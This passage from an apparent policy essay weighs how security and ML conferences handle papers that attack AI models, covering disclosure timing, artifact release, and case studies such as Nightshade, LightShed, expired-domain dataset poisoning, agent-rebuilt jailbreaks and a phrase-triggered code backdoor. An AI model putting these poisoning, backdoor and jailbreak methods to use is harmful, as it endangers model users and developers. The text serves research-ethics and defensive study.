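According to Hantke and colleagues, when a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members usually read it, question the authors through the submission website, and make a recommendation to the program chairs. IEEE S&P's 2021 plan would have let its committee reject papers outright, but the committee chairs Hantke and colleagues interviewed said they could only advise. They therefore have about as much authority as the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS.

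The program chairs can also accept a paper and publish an ethics statement with it. This happened in 2015 with the paper on Encore, a project to measure internet censorship, after critics warned that the project could endanger users in countries with repressive governments.

### Submitting an attack to USENIX Security

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules of the four. In 2025 it began requiring every paper to discuss ethics, but it told authors that they need not follow its ethics guidelines precisely. For the August 2026 conference, authors must carry out the analysis that the guidelines describe or justify using another method.

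USENIX Security lists jailbreaks, data poisoning and backdoors as in scope, but only if they matter to people who secure computer systems. A paper must also include a threat model that sets out who the attacker is, which part of the system is exposed, how widely the attack applies and how practical it is. An attack that works only under artificial laboratory conditions would be hard to defend as practical. Although the threat model is a technical requirement, it also gives ethics reviewers much of the information they need to judge the danger.

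Authors register the paper a week before the deadline, when they attest that they believe the research was ethical and that their plans for after publication are too. For an attack paper, those plans would include what happens to the code.

The paper must contain an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. By default, the appendix contains a stakeholder analysis, which begins with a list of everyone the research might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for this task, separates direct stakeholders, such as the people who maintain the software under study, from indirect ones, such as its users. The list can include attackers, who stand to gain from the paper.

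The authors then explain how the research affected each group and how publication might affect it. They describe the steps they took to reduce harm and acknowledge any harm that remains. They must also justify the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it, so a harmless experiment can still fail the analysis if publishing the result would be dangerous. USENIX Security reminds authors and reviewers that the right choice may be not to begin a study, or not to publish its results once it is finished.

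Authors cannot justify an attack paper solely by citing an IRB's approval or earlier papers that did something similar. The balance of harm and benefit may have changed since those earlier papers. Defenders probably learn less from the hundredth demonstration of a jailbreak than from the first, but the new prompts may be just as useful to an attacker. Ethics reviewers at the ACL conferences, by contrast, measure a paper against the current norms of the field.

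Three further parts of the guidelines apply to many jailbreak papers. Researchers who test a live service must consider the cost to the provider and the effect on other customers, and scale the experiment down where they can. If they break the provider's terms of service, they must have weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate. Researchers must also explain how they looked after team members who might see disturbing material, such as replies from a jailbroken model.

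#### Disclosure before submission

USENIX Security expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, so delay leaves users exposed, and the responsible company may need time to prepare a fix. If the authors have told nobody by the time they submit, the conference may reject the paper unless they give convincing reasons why waiting is better for users or the public. In 2025 it could ask for a major revision instead, but it dropped that option for 2026. The paper must name everyone the authors notified and describe the outcome.

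When a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX Security suggests reporting it through a coordinating body, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This might help with a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models.

Other security conferences allow more time. Under Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette*, whose rules are adapted from those of IEEE S&P, authors notify the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication. They can wait until after submission if the paper explains their plan. USENIX Security's rule starts the process earlier but sets no minimum gap between notice and publication. Because the conference allows preprints during review, authors could email a company on Monday, submit on Tuesday and post a preprint on Wednesday without missing a deadline, though they would struggle to defend this in the stakeholder analysis.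 The ACL's 30-day minimum, which covers preprints, would prevent that schedule.

In practice, the conference's timetable delays publication by months. Papers submitted in the second cycle, by 5 February 2026, came out on 12 August, about six months later. First-cycle papers normally came out after their final versions were due in January, but authors could ask for an embargo until the conference opened, which gave a company almost a year from the August 2025 submission deadline. The embargo binds only the conference and does not affect a preprint that is already online.

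#### Artifacts at submission

A second compulsory appendix, "Open Science", lists the artifacts that reviewers need to evaluate the paper and explains how to get them. For 2026, USENIX Security moved the deadline for sharing artifacts up to the submission date, and authors must remove their names from what they share. If a paper is accepted, anything its authors shared at submission must remain publicly available, and a separate committee checks this.

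Authors can withhold an artifact if they explain why. One of the reasons USENIX Security accepts is "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". Others include licensing restrictions and harm to the people studied. Without the exception for attacks, jailbreak researchers would have to publish a working tool to get their paper accepted.

### Openness against restraint

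The hypocrite commits case is a good argument for the artifact rule. The reviewers trusted the authors' description of the experiment, and the committee found the problems only when it examined the patches. Similarly, if a jailbreak paper reports a 90 per cent success rate, readers cannot tell without the prompts and replies whether the model gave real help or merely stopped refusing.

The same files can save an attacker most of the work. Davis and colleagues note that a new exploit may inspire malicious actors before anyone has deployed a defence, even when the researchers disclosed it properly. Publishing defences also carries a risk, since attackers study them to find ways around them.

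USENIX Security deals with this conflict by treating secrecy as temporary. This suits ordinary software, where the authors can release their code once the vendor issues a patch, but it suits jailbreaks less well. A company may block the prompts in the paper without fixing the underlying weakness, so that a search program finds new ones the next day. It is unclear whether blocking the prompts counts as deploying a defence. With an open-weight model, some copies will stay unprotected whatever the developer does. The exception would then either last forever or end while the attack still worked, and the rules do not specify who decides.

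The rule on continued availability may also unintentionally discourage authors from showing reviewers dangerous prompts. Authors might be willing to show them to a few reviewers in confidence, but anything they share at submission must stay public if the paper is accepted. The cautious choice is to withhold the prompts from reviewers as well and explain why, which leaves reviewers less able to check the work. An arrangement like the one in *Unvalidated Trust*, where reviewers and affected companies received a restricted set of files, would avoid this. USENIX Security's chairs might agree to such an arrangement, but the published rules do not describe one.

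### When the reviewer works for the company

Disclosure before submission also helps in the earlier case of a reviewer who learns from a confidential submission that their employer's product has a severe flaw. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues, 2023) includes this case in a set of moral dilemmas for security researchers.

Kohno and colleagues analyse their dilemmas using consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and deontology, which judges it by duties and rights. A simple consequentialist argument for telling the company is that it could fix the flaw before an attacker found it, which might protect millions of people with little harm to the authors. But if researchers learned that reviewers passed on what they read, they might stop submitting papers about unpatched flaws or hide details from reviewers, which could make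 users worse off in the long run.

In deontological terms, the reviewer made a promise. The authors submitted their work on the understanding that reviewers would use it only to decide on publication, and the employer has no right to benefit from it. But users also have a claim not to be left in danger by someone who could help them, so appealing to duties does not give a simple answer either.

USENIX Security lets reviewers read submissions only to evaluate them, which suggests that they should not tell others about the attacks they read about. Its listed conflicts of interest, like those at NeurIPS, cover ties to the authors, such as a shared employer, a recent collaboration or funding, but not working for the company whose product the authors attacked. An OpenAI employee could therefore review a paper on jailbreaking an OpenAI model.

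The reviewer's third option is to get the authors to notify the employer themselves. A USENIX Security paper must name the people its authors have notified, so the reviewer can see whether the employer is on the list. If it isn't, the reviewer can raise the omission in the review or with the chairs, who can press the authors without passing anything to the company. This breaks no confidence and may get the flaw fixed, though more slowly. It fails if the authors have delayed deliberately and refuse to change their minds. Reviewers at a conference that lets authors wait until after submission to notify anyone are more likely to be left with only the other two options.

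Reviewers may find it hard to keep attacks on AI models confidential. A reviewer whose job is to improve a model's safety filters cannot forget a new way past them. Even without telling anyone, the reviewer might start testing for similar attacks the following week, and could not easily say whether the idea came from the paper. Assigning such papers to people who don't work for the affected company would prevent this, but would exclude some of the most knowledgeable reviewers.

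### Two invented papers at three conferences

The following two papers are invented, to show how much depends on where researchers submit.

In the first case, a university team has written a program that searches for wordings that make AI models stop refusing. It works on hosted models from two companies and on one open-weight model. The team has 300 successful prompts and the models' replies, some of which contain dangerous instructions. The deadline is a month away, and the team has not told anyone about the attack.

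At NeurIPS, authors should follow each company's procedure for reporting flaws, but they can wait until the day they submit and don't have to prove they did it. They complete the checklist and may describe the method without releasing the program. If they do upload the program, the reviewers might never open it. A reviewer who is worried about the prompts can flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers might then advise the authors to remove the prompts but cannot require it.

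ICML requires the authors to discuss the risks of their method. If they argue that the program is a general-purpose search tool and that jailbreaking is only one speculative use, a reviewer should not accept this, because every experiment in the paper is a jailbreak. It is unclear whether they must contact the companies. None of the categories a reviewer could use to flag the paper mentions attacks. The authors could quite possibly publish without warning anyone and without clearly breaking a rule.

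USENIX Security would require the team to write to both companies and to the developer of the open-weight model before submitting, or to prepare a convincing argument for waiting. The paper's ethics appendix would have to cover the companies' customers, anyone the dangerous instructions could harm, and the students who read 300 replies to score them. It would also have to address the cost of the queries and any breach of the companies' terms.

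The team could use the exception to withhold the program and the prompts until the two companies have defences in place. The open-weight model is harder to handle, because the team cannot promise that every copy will ever be safe. The team could release the scoring method, the success rates and a redacted sample of replies, and explain why the rest must stay private. The reviewers would then have to decide whether that is enough to check the results.

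In the second paper, researchers trained a small language model on their own computers and added a few hundred poisoned documents to the training text. Whenever a certain phrase appears in a prompt, the model writes code with a security hole. The researchers want to publish the poisoned documents, the script that generated them and the backdoored model.

NeurIPS's disclosure sentence is of little use here, because nobody else owns the system that the authors attacked. The clause on high-risk models is more relevant, since a reviewer could fairly ask the authors to put access conditions on the backdoored model so that no one mistakes it for an ordinary one and builds a product with it. At ICML, the authors would have to describe the risk to developers who train on public text, and ICML would strongly encourage them to suggest a remedy, such as a way to screen for the poisoned documents. The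 exemption for speculative uses would not apply, because the method is designed to make a model misbehave.

If a paper submitted to USENIX Security described a weakness that could affect any company training models on web pages, its authors would have to decide whom to notify. They could contact the largest developers, approach a body such as CISA, or argue that the technique is too general for disclosure to help. That argument might succeed, but they would have to make it in the paper.

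If the authors put the poisoned documents in a public repository, the artifact rule would require the documents to stay there, and a company gathering training data could collect them by accident. The authors could reduce this risk by publishing the files in an encrypted archive with the password in the paper, so that a person could open them but an automatic collector probably would not. They could also withhold the documents under the exception for undeployed defences.

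If the same authors had gone further and inserted their documents into public web pages to see whether a company's next model would pick up the backdoor, a NeurIPS reviewer could have flagged this as a possible breach of the conference's code. An ICML reviewer could have used the category for responsible research practice. USENIX Security would have treated it as an experiment on a live system without consent, and its reviewers could have asked why a simulation would not have done just as well, a question IEEE S&P asked too late in 2021. Apologising in the paper would not have helped if the authors had foreseen the danger, because USENIX Security considers it unethical to run a study despite expecting harm and then advise others on how to avoid that harm.

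## The case for publishing attacks in full

USENIX Security lets authors withhold an attack's code until defences are in place. Many security researchers would rather publish the method and code together. Lent and colleagues say that full public disclosure in cybersecurity normally includes the code other researchers need, and they recommend the same for language models "when appropriate". Authors who withhold code should explain why in the paper, and should consider whether an attack with code too dangerous to release ought to be public at all.

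There are four main arguments for full release. Each makes its own assumptions, so someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### Secrecy is hard to keep

Security researchers call reliance on secrecy "security through obscurity". According to Lent and colleagues, most of the field has rejected it because secrets are difficult to keep and make people feel safer than they are. One example is Clipper, a US encryption standard of the 1990s that gave law enforcement a way to listen in. As Communications of the ACM recounts, Matt Blaze discovered in 1994 that users could get around the monitoring, even though the designers had restricted access to the system's workings.

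The argument is strongest for simple attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which make faint changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them cannot imitate them properly. The researchers got past all three by combining standard image-processing techniques that were already available when the tools came out, and they believe even unskilled forgers could have done the same from the start. Hiding the method would have protected few artists and given the rest false confidence.

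More recent work supports the same view. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models can now defeat such protections, and warns that the threat may grow as these models improve. *ADVERSA* applies similar reasoning to its well-known jailbreak framings.

These arguments assume that other people would soon find the attack anyway, which is less likely if a specialist team needed months to develop it. An essay published by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, makes this objection. Its author, who admits to having helped spread the slogan "no security through obscurity", argues that secrecy does provide some security because it makes an attacker work harder. In some cases, the author writes, the public is in little danger "UNTIL some yahoo publishes the vulnerability and an exploit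 far and wide". But the author also criticises owners who try to suppress a known flaw indefinitely, so the objection supports delaying publication more than it supports permanent secrecy.

Clipper is also an imperfect precedent. Its designers hid the workings of a product that outsiders could examine, whereas an unpublished jailbreak may exist only in one laboratory's files. Other people can still find the same weakness by probing the model, but they have to know what to look for.

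### Attackers have more time than defenders

Lent and colleagues argue that criminals will always make time to rebuild an attack that was published without code. Defenders may never do so, because they are busy investigating alerts, responding to incidents and maintaining their systems. A defender who knows about an attack but cannot run it has no easy way to find out whether their own system is vulnerable, which limits the benefit of raising awareness, a reason authors often give for publishing attack papers.

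Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 to show how fast attackers move. Rapid7 found that attackers had exploited more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The figure is for ordinary software. An opponent of full release could also cite it, because if attackers need less than a day, ready-made code may reach them before most defenders have read the paper.

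The argument also assumes that the attackers who matter can rebuild the attack without the published code. Some cannot, and they need the code to carry it out. Only evidence about actual misuse can show how many such people there are and whether they use research papers at all.

### AI agents can rebuild attacks from papers

Rebuilding a jailbreak no longer takes much human time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns a paper into a working program. One agent reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. If the program's success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published rate, another agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it.

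The team tried the system on 30 published jailbreaks. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of them and had only the paper for the other eight. The agents took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, although the rates for individual attacks were as much as 16 points lower or 20 points higher.

The eight attacks without code are the best test of what withholding code achieves. Their success rates averaged about four percentage points below the published figures, and each still worked at least 75 per cent of the time on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models.

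Fang and colleagues also took five attacks that had public code and let the agents rebuild each one with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent from the paper alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, compared with the 77 per cent reported in the original papers. The code added only about five percentage points for two of the attacks, but almost 49 for the most elaborate one. The researchers had chosen some of the five because the agents had done especially well on them with the code, so the average may exaggerate how much code usually helps.

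Withholding the code for a simple jailbreak may delay an attacker by half an hour. It still offers some protection when the jailbreak is complicated, because agents working from the paper's text produce a much weaker version. That protection will probably shrink, since the agents ran on models from late 2025 and newer models should be better at filling in what a paper leaves out. The experiment covered only text jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internals, not data poisoning, where rebuilding an attack can require training a model as well as writing code.

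These results weaken the case for withholding code, but they also weaken the argument about defenders' time. A busy company can run the same agents, so it now loses less time when a paper omits its code. The more important choice is now how much of the method to describe. Many jailbreaks consist mostly of templates, which the planning agent copies from the paper, so publishing the templates without the code withholds very little.

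Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices. Their paper links to the system's code.

### Defences need working attacks to test against

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers usually test defences against jailbreaks with a fixed list of harmful prompts or a weak automatic search. A defence can pass such a test and still fail against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

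Defenders cannot easily produce strong attacks themselves. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) explains that there are so many ways to attack a language model that automatic search works poorly, and that attacks increasingly depend on human improvisation. Developers therefore need a wide variety of attacks found by other people. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 jailbreaks on ten models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looked the safest. Half of the attacks never worked on it and the average success rate was about 9 per cent, but one attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time. A developer with a smaller collection could easily have missed that attack.

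Defenders who reconstruct an attack themselves may also produce a weaker version and underestimate the threat. After Hönig and colleagues told the makers of Glaze about their attack, the Glaze team wrote its own version to test against. Hönig and colleagues then shared their code, and the Glaze team acknowledged in its reply that this code produced better images than its own version had.

But the argument shows only that defenders need working attack code, and the Glaze team got that code privately. It supports public release if authors cannot identify all the defenders or decide whom to trust. Private sharing was easy with Glaze because it has one team behind it, but thousands of companies may be building on an open-weight model, and nobody has a list of them.

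Public code can also give false reassurance. If a developer trains a model to refuse one published set of prompts and then tests it on the same set, the model will look safe even if the underlying weakness remains. Released attacks are most useful to people who modify them. Whether publication has improved defences is a separate question.

### Other scientists must be able to check the results

Hidden mistakes can make a result look much better than it is. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a bug in the evaluation code of a paper on protecting classifiers from inputs designed to fool them. After Carlini changed one line, the attack reduced the model's accuracy to zero. That paper proposed a defence, but a bug could inflate an attack's success rate just as easily.

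Hönig and colleagues had to test Glaze without its code, which was not public and which its makers could not share. They found that the app protected pictures much less well than its makers had reported. After the makers supplied their training script, Hönig and colleagues traced the discrepancy to small differences between that script and their own. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents another tool for removing Glaze's changes, reports that the app could not be run from a command line and estimates that processing a larger collection of pictures would take four to seven months on a single graphics card.

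Someone who favours restraint could reply that checking a result takes only a few competent people, and that authors could give them the files in confidence. Publishing the code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Carlini points out that the defence paper's figures contained evidence that its evaluation was faulty, yet IEEE S&P's reviewers accepted the paper.

However, private access lets authors choose who checks their work, and they are unlikely to choose their harshest critics. A trusted third party could solve this by deciding who gets the files, but someone would have to run it.

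### Nightshade and LightShed

The University of Chicago team that made Glaze also built Nightshade, a tool that damages image generators (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but relatively few show any one subject. Only about 0.1 per cent of the pictures in the collection the team studied had "dog" in the caption. An attacker who wants to corrupt how a model draws dogs therefore has to outweigh only those pictures and some closely related ones.

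Nightshade makes barely visible changes to pictures so that a model trained on them learns a false association and might draw a cat when asked for a dog. In tests on Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, about 100 altered pictures were enough to poison one subject. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy". When the researchers poisoned 250 subjects at once, the model's pictures deteriorated even for subjects they had not targeted.

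IEEE S&P published the Nightshade paper in 2024. The team released the tool as a free app for Windows and Mac, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI had heard about the work before publication.

Shan and colleagues gave a poisoning tool to the public to make it expensive for AI companies to ignore artists who ask them not to train on their work. Companies can ignore these requests, and nobody can reliably tell when they do. The added expense might push companies towards paying for licences. The team also argued that companies that learned to detect the poisoned pictures would presumably leave them out of their training data, which is what the artists had asked for.

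*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at USENIX Security, undermined that answer by describing a system that finds and removes the hidden changes. The researchers used the freely available protection tools to produce as many altered pictures as they needed, then trained LightShed to recognise the pattern. It detected 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. A company with such a system could clean the pictures and train on them, so it would have no reason to leave them out.

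Nightshade's release gave artists a tool and researchers the material to defeat it. By then, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined total of more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project's website.

The LightShed researchers said they wanted to warn artists and encourage better tools. "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk," Foerster said in a University of Cambridge announcement. They published the method but not the code, which other researchers can request by email for research use only. GLEAN's developers were more cautious. They contacted the Glaze team several times without getting an answer, and decided not to publish their code until they got one.

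### Who is the attacker?

Both papers describe their own work as an attack. Shan and colleagues call the person who poisons the data an attacker, but recommend Nightshade to artists as a defence. Foerster and colleagues call LightShed a "depoisoning attack", although cleaning poisoned training data is normally a defender's job. Anyone who regards training on artists' work without permission as theft will see Nightshade as protection and LightShed as a way to defeat it, while someone who thinks such training is legitimate will see Nightshade as sabotage and LightShed as a way to repair the damage.

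The argument about time applies differently to Nightshade and LightShed. Few artists could have built Nightshade from the paper, so the app made a great difference to them. AI companies employ people who could rebuild LightShed from its description, so withholding the code is unlikely to stop them for long. Publishing the code would not have helped most artists directly, because they rely on toolmakers to improve their protection, and toolmakers can ask for the code. A ready-made tool matters most to people who could not build one themselves, so a reviewer should ask who those people are and what they would do with it.

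Even a warning is of limited use to artists whose pictures are already online. Hönig and colleagues point out that once someone has downloaded a protected picture, the artist cannot change the protection on that copy. The Glaze team responded to the attack with a stronger version, 2.1, and expects artists to treat their pictures again as tools improve. This helps with new downloads, but a company that kept the old files can use any method researchers publish later to remove the protection.

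The Glaze team also rejects what it takes to be Hönig and colleagues' main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though people sometimes get past them. *Glaze* (2023) adds that the team had repeatedly told users that the tool was not a permanent solution. An artist who understood this would not have had the false sense of security that critics of secrecy warn about. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part in a study exposing the tools' weaknesses, even though the research was supposed to protect them.

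Nightshade also affects people on neither side of the dispute, because it changes a model for all its users, including those who have never imitated an artist. Someone with no artwork to protect could use the same technique to sabotage a competitor. The four arguments for full release do not settle whether protecting artists justifies that harm, because they rely on the assumption that everyone agrees on who the defenders are.

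## The case for telling the developer first

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing an attack at once and keeping it secret. The researcher warns the developer and waits before publishing. This only makes sense if somebody can fix the flaw and the researcher can reach them.

### Why the order matters

An attacker can try a jailbreak minutes after reading about it. The developer needs longer to respond, because it has to reproduce the attack, work out which models it affects, build a fix and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Private notice lets the developer start this work before attackers can read about the jailbreak.

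Publishing an attack also ends the chance to warn the developer privately, so telling the developer first is safer for researchers who are unsure how dangerous their attack is. They can still publish later, and the developer's reply may help them judge the danger.

A company may ignore a private report, especially if the fix is expensive and nobody outside the company knows about the flaw. The promise to publish on a set date gives it a reason to hurry. Researchers give up most of their influence over the company if they agree to wait until it is ready, however long that takes.

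A short embargo keeps much of the benefit of full release, because other scientists can check the results and defenders can have the code once it ends. A stronger objection to waiting is that secrets are hard to keep, since somebody else may find the flaw during the embargo.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that other people independently find the same flaw once a year on average, and are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that someone finds it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/365), which is about 22 per cent for a 90-day embargo and about 8 per cent for the ACL's 30-day minimum.

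The rate makes a large difference:

| How often others find the flaw, on average | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo | 180-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 8% | 22% | 39% |
| Once a quarter | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| Once a month | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

These figures need to be compared with the exposure from publishing immediately. Suppose the developer needs the full 90 days to build a fix. Publishing on the first day exposes users for all 90. Under an embargo, they are exposed only from the day somebody else finds the flaw, if anyone does. If rediscovery happens at a rate of once a year, exposure averages about ten days, even if everyone who finds the flaw uses it immediately. At once a month, it averages about 61 days, which is still less than 90. Frequent rediscovery is therefore a good reason to set a short deadline and press the developer to hurry, but a weaker reason to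 publish at once.

The calculation assumes that users can do nothing to protect themselves. That is roughly true of people who use a hosted chatbot. But a company running an open-weight model could add its own filter if it knew about the attack, and an embargo delays that. The calculation also assumes that a working fix will arrive, since otherwise waiting only postpones the exposure.

Once a year is an assumption, and the real rate for jailbreaks is hard to estimate because attackers don't announce what they find. Skilled testers can find jailbreaks quickly, though. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of the four leading models tested. The UK AI Security Institute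 found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing by the think tank CNAS.

But two teams that each find a jailbreak quickly may not find the same one. If a model has hundreds, any particular one could stay undiscovered for a long time. Keeping it secret would protect few people, though, because attackers could use the others.

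### Poisoning a dataset for $60

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used coordinated disclosure for a poisoning attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (posted in 2023, published by IEEE S&P in 2024). Many of the datasets used to train image generators, including LAION-400M, contain only captions and web addresses, and anyone training a model downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset's images after that gets the replacement instead of the image the dataset's creators saw.

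The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some expired domains to see whether people still requested pictures from them, but never supplied a poisoned one. Unlike the University of Minnesota's kernel experiment, the study put nothing harmful into a system other people relied on.

A second attack used Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of its text that developers use for training. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but the snapshots' timing was predictable enough that an attacker could alter an article just before the snapshot reached it, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change.

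The researchers notified Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. They recommended that the maintainers list a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) for every picture, so that downloaders could discard any picture that no longer matched. The maintainers of six datasets did so, and the researchers added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in a random order or holding back recent edits until volunteers had time to review them.

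Those remedies leave gaps. A hash check cannot distinguish a poisoned picture from an original that the website has resized, so strict checking throws away good data. The check protects only developers who switch it on. It also cannot help with material a company collects straight from the web, because nobody has recorded what those pages ought to contain. The open web also has no maintainer to notify.

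Anthropic's later experiment planted a backdoor using 250 documents, which makes small amounts of poison look more worrying. Text documents and pictures are not directly comparable, but 40,000 pictures is far more than 250 documents.

Disclosure achieved a fair amount here because the researchers could list ten maintainers and offer each an easy remedy. Researchers who find a jailbreak often have no such list and no remedy to offer.

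### Finding someone to tell

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no reporting channel, and only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Companies were more willing to accept reports of flaws that resembled ordinary security problems. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for jailbreaks.

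Researchers may not know about existing reporting channels. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *FLARE-AI* by comparing 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulting 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or unsure which one to use. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

The reporting forms range from seven fields to 53, and often omit details that the developer needs. Most ask for the model's name, but don't ask for its exact version or whether the reporter used it through the website or another company's product. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to. The people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to deal with first, since a developer with three days until publication has to work differently from one with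 90.

Reporting a jailbreak takes more paperwork when it works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company cannot assume that the others will hear about it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a jailbreak report that received only an automated reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes.

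Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because they fear being sued. If a company records a danger, the record is evidence that the company knew, which could help someone harmed later to prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular failure to respond, and reports would also go unanswered if a company had too few people to read them.

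### Agreements that never expire

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to report jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be admitted to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

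These agreements can keep a researcher silent indefinitely, whereas coordinated disclosure ends the silence on a known date. A university researcher who signed one might satisfy a conference's rule on telling the developer but lose the right to publish the paper. The agreements also don't make clear whether researchers may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign, or are rejected by the programme, have no official way to report this kind of jailbreak.

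Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a company needs some protection, because a participant who published too early could help someone cause serious harm. They propose a narrower agreement that would keep the full prompts and harmful replies confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies before then. Those terms would be enough for many conference papers, though reviewers would still need some way to check the results.

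The companies also decide how serious each report is, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. A low grade could affect the embargo, because the company may not hurry to fix something it considers trivial. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a serious flaw makes a better paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore recommend that companies publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

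### Can a developer fix a jailbreak?

Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that users can mark a reply as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but have nowhere to describe the method that produced it and get no acknowledgement.

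Google's main point, which those complaints do not answer, is that a 90-day deadline achieves little if a company needs years to fix a weakness. The company will miss the deadline, and the researcher will publish an attack that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise that fixes take years. They say some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

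Blocking known examples of an attack is easier than removing the weakness behind them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine learning flaws are often only partial fixes, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Ordinary software patches can also fail, but a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. A model's refusals come from patterns it learned in training, so a developer can't look up the line of code that lets a particular jailbreak through.

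Some models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks that have been public for years. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known techniques on eight open-weight models. Unsafe replies rose from about 11 per cent without the jailbreaks to about 19 per cent with them. Role-play, one of the oldest techniques, was among the most effective. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they had learned to recognise the signs of a jailbreak. The benchmark did not test hosted models, whose developers can add and update filters, so it may understate what a developer can do after receiving a report.

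Google's objection is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a complete fix than against accepting reports. A developer who receives the prompts can try to block them before the paper appears. Blocking them should take days or weeks, so researchers could reasonably set a short embargo, though the attack may still be harmful afterwards.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Filters in Fable 5 were supposed to block such dangerous work.

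Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the filters and promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

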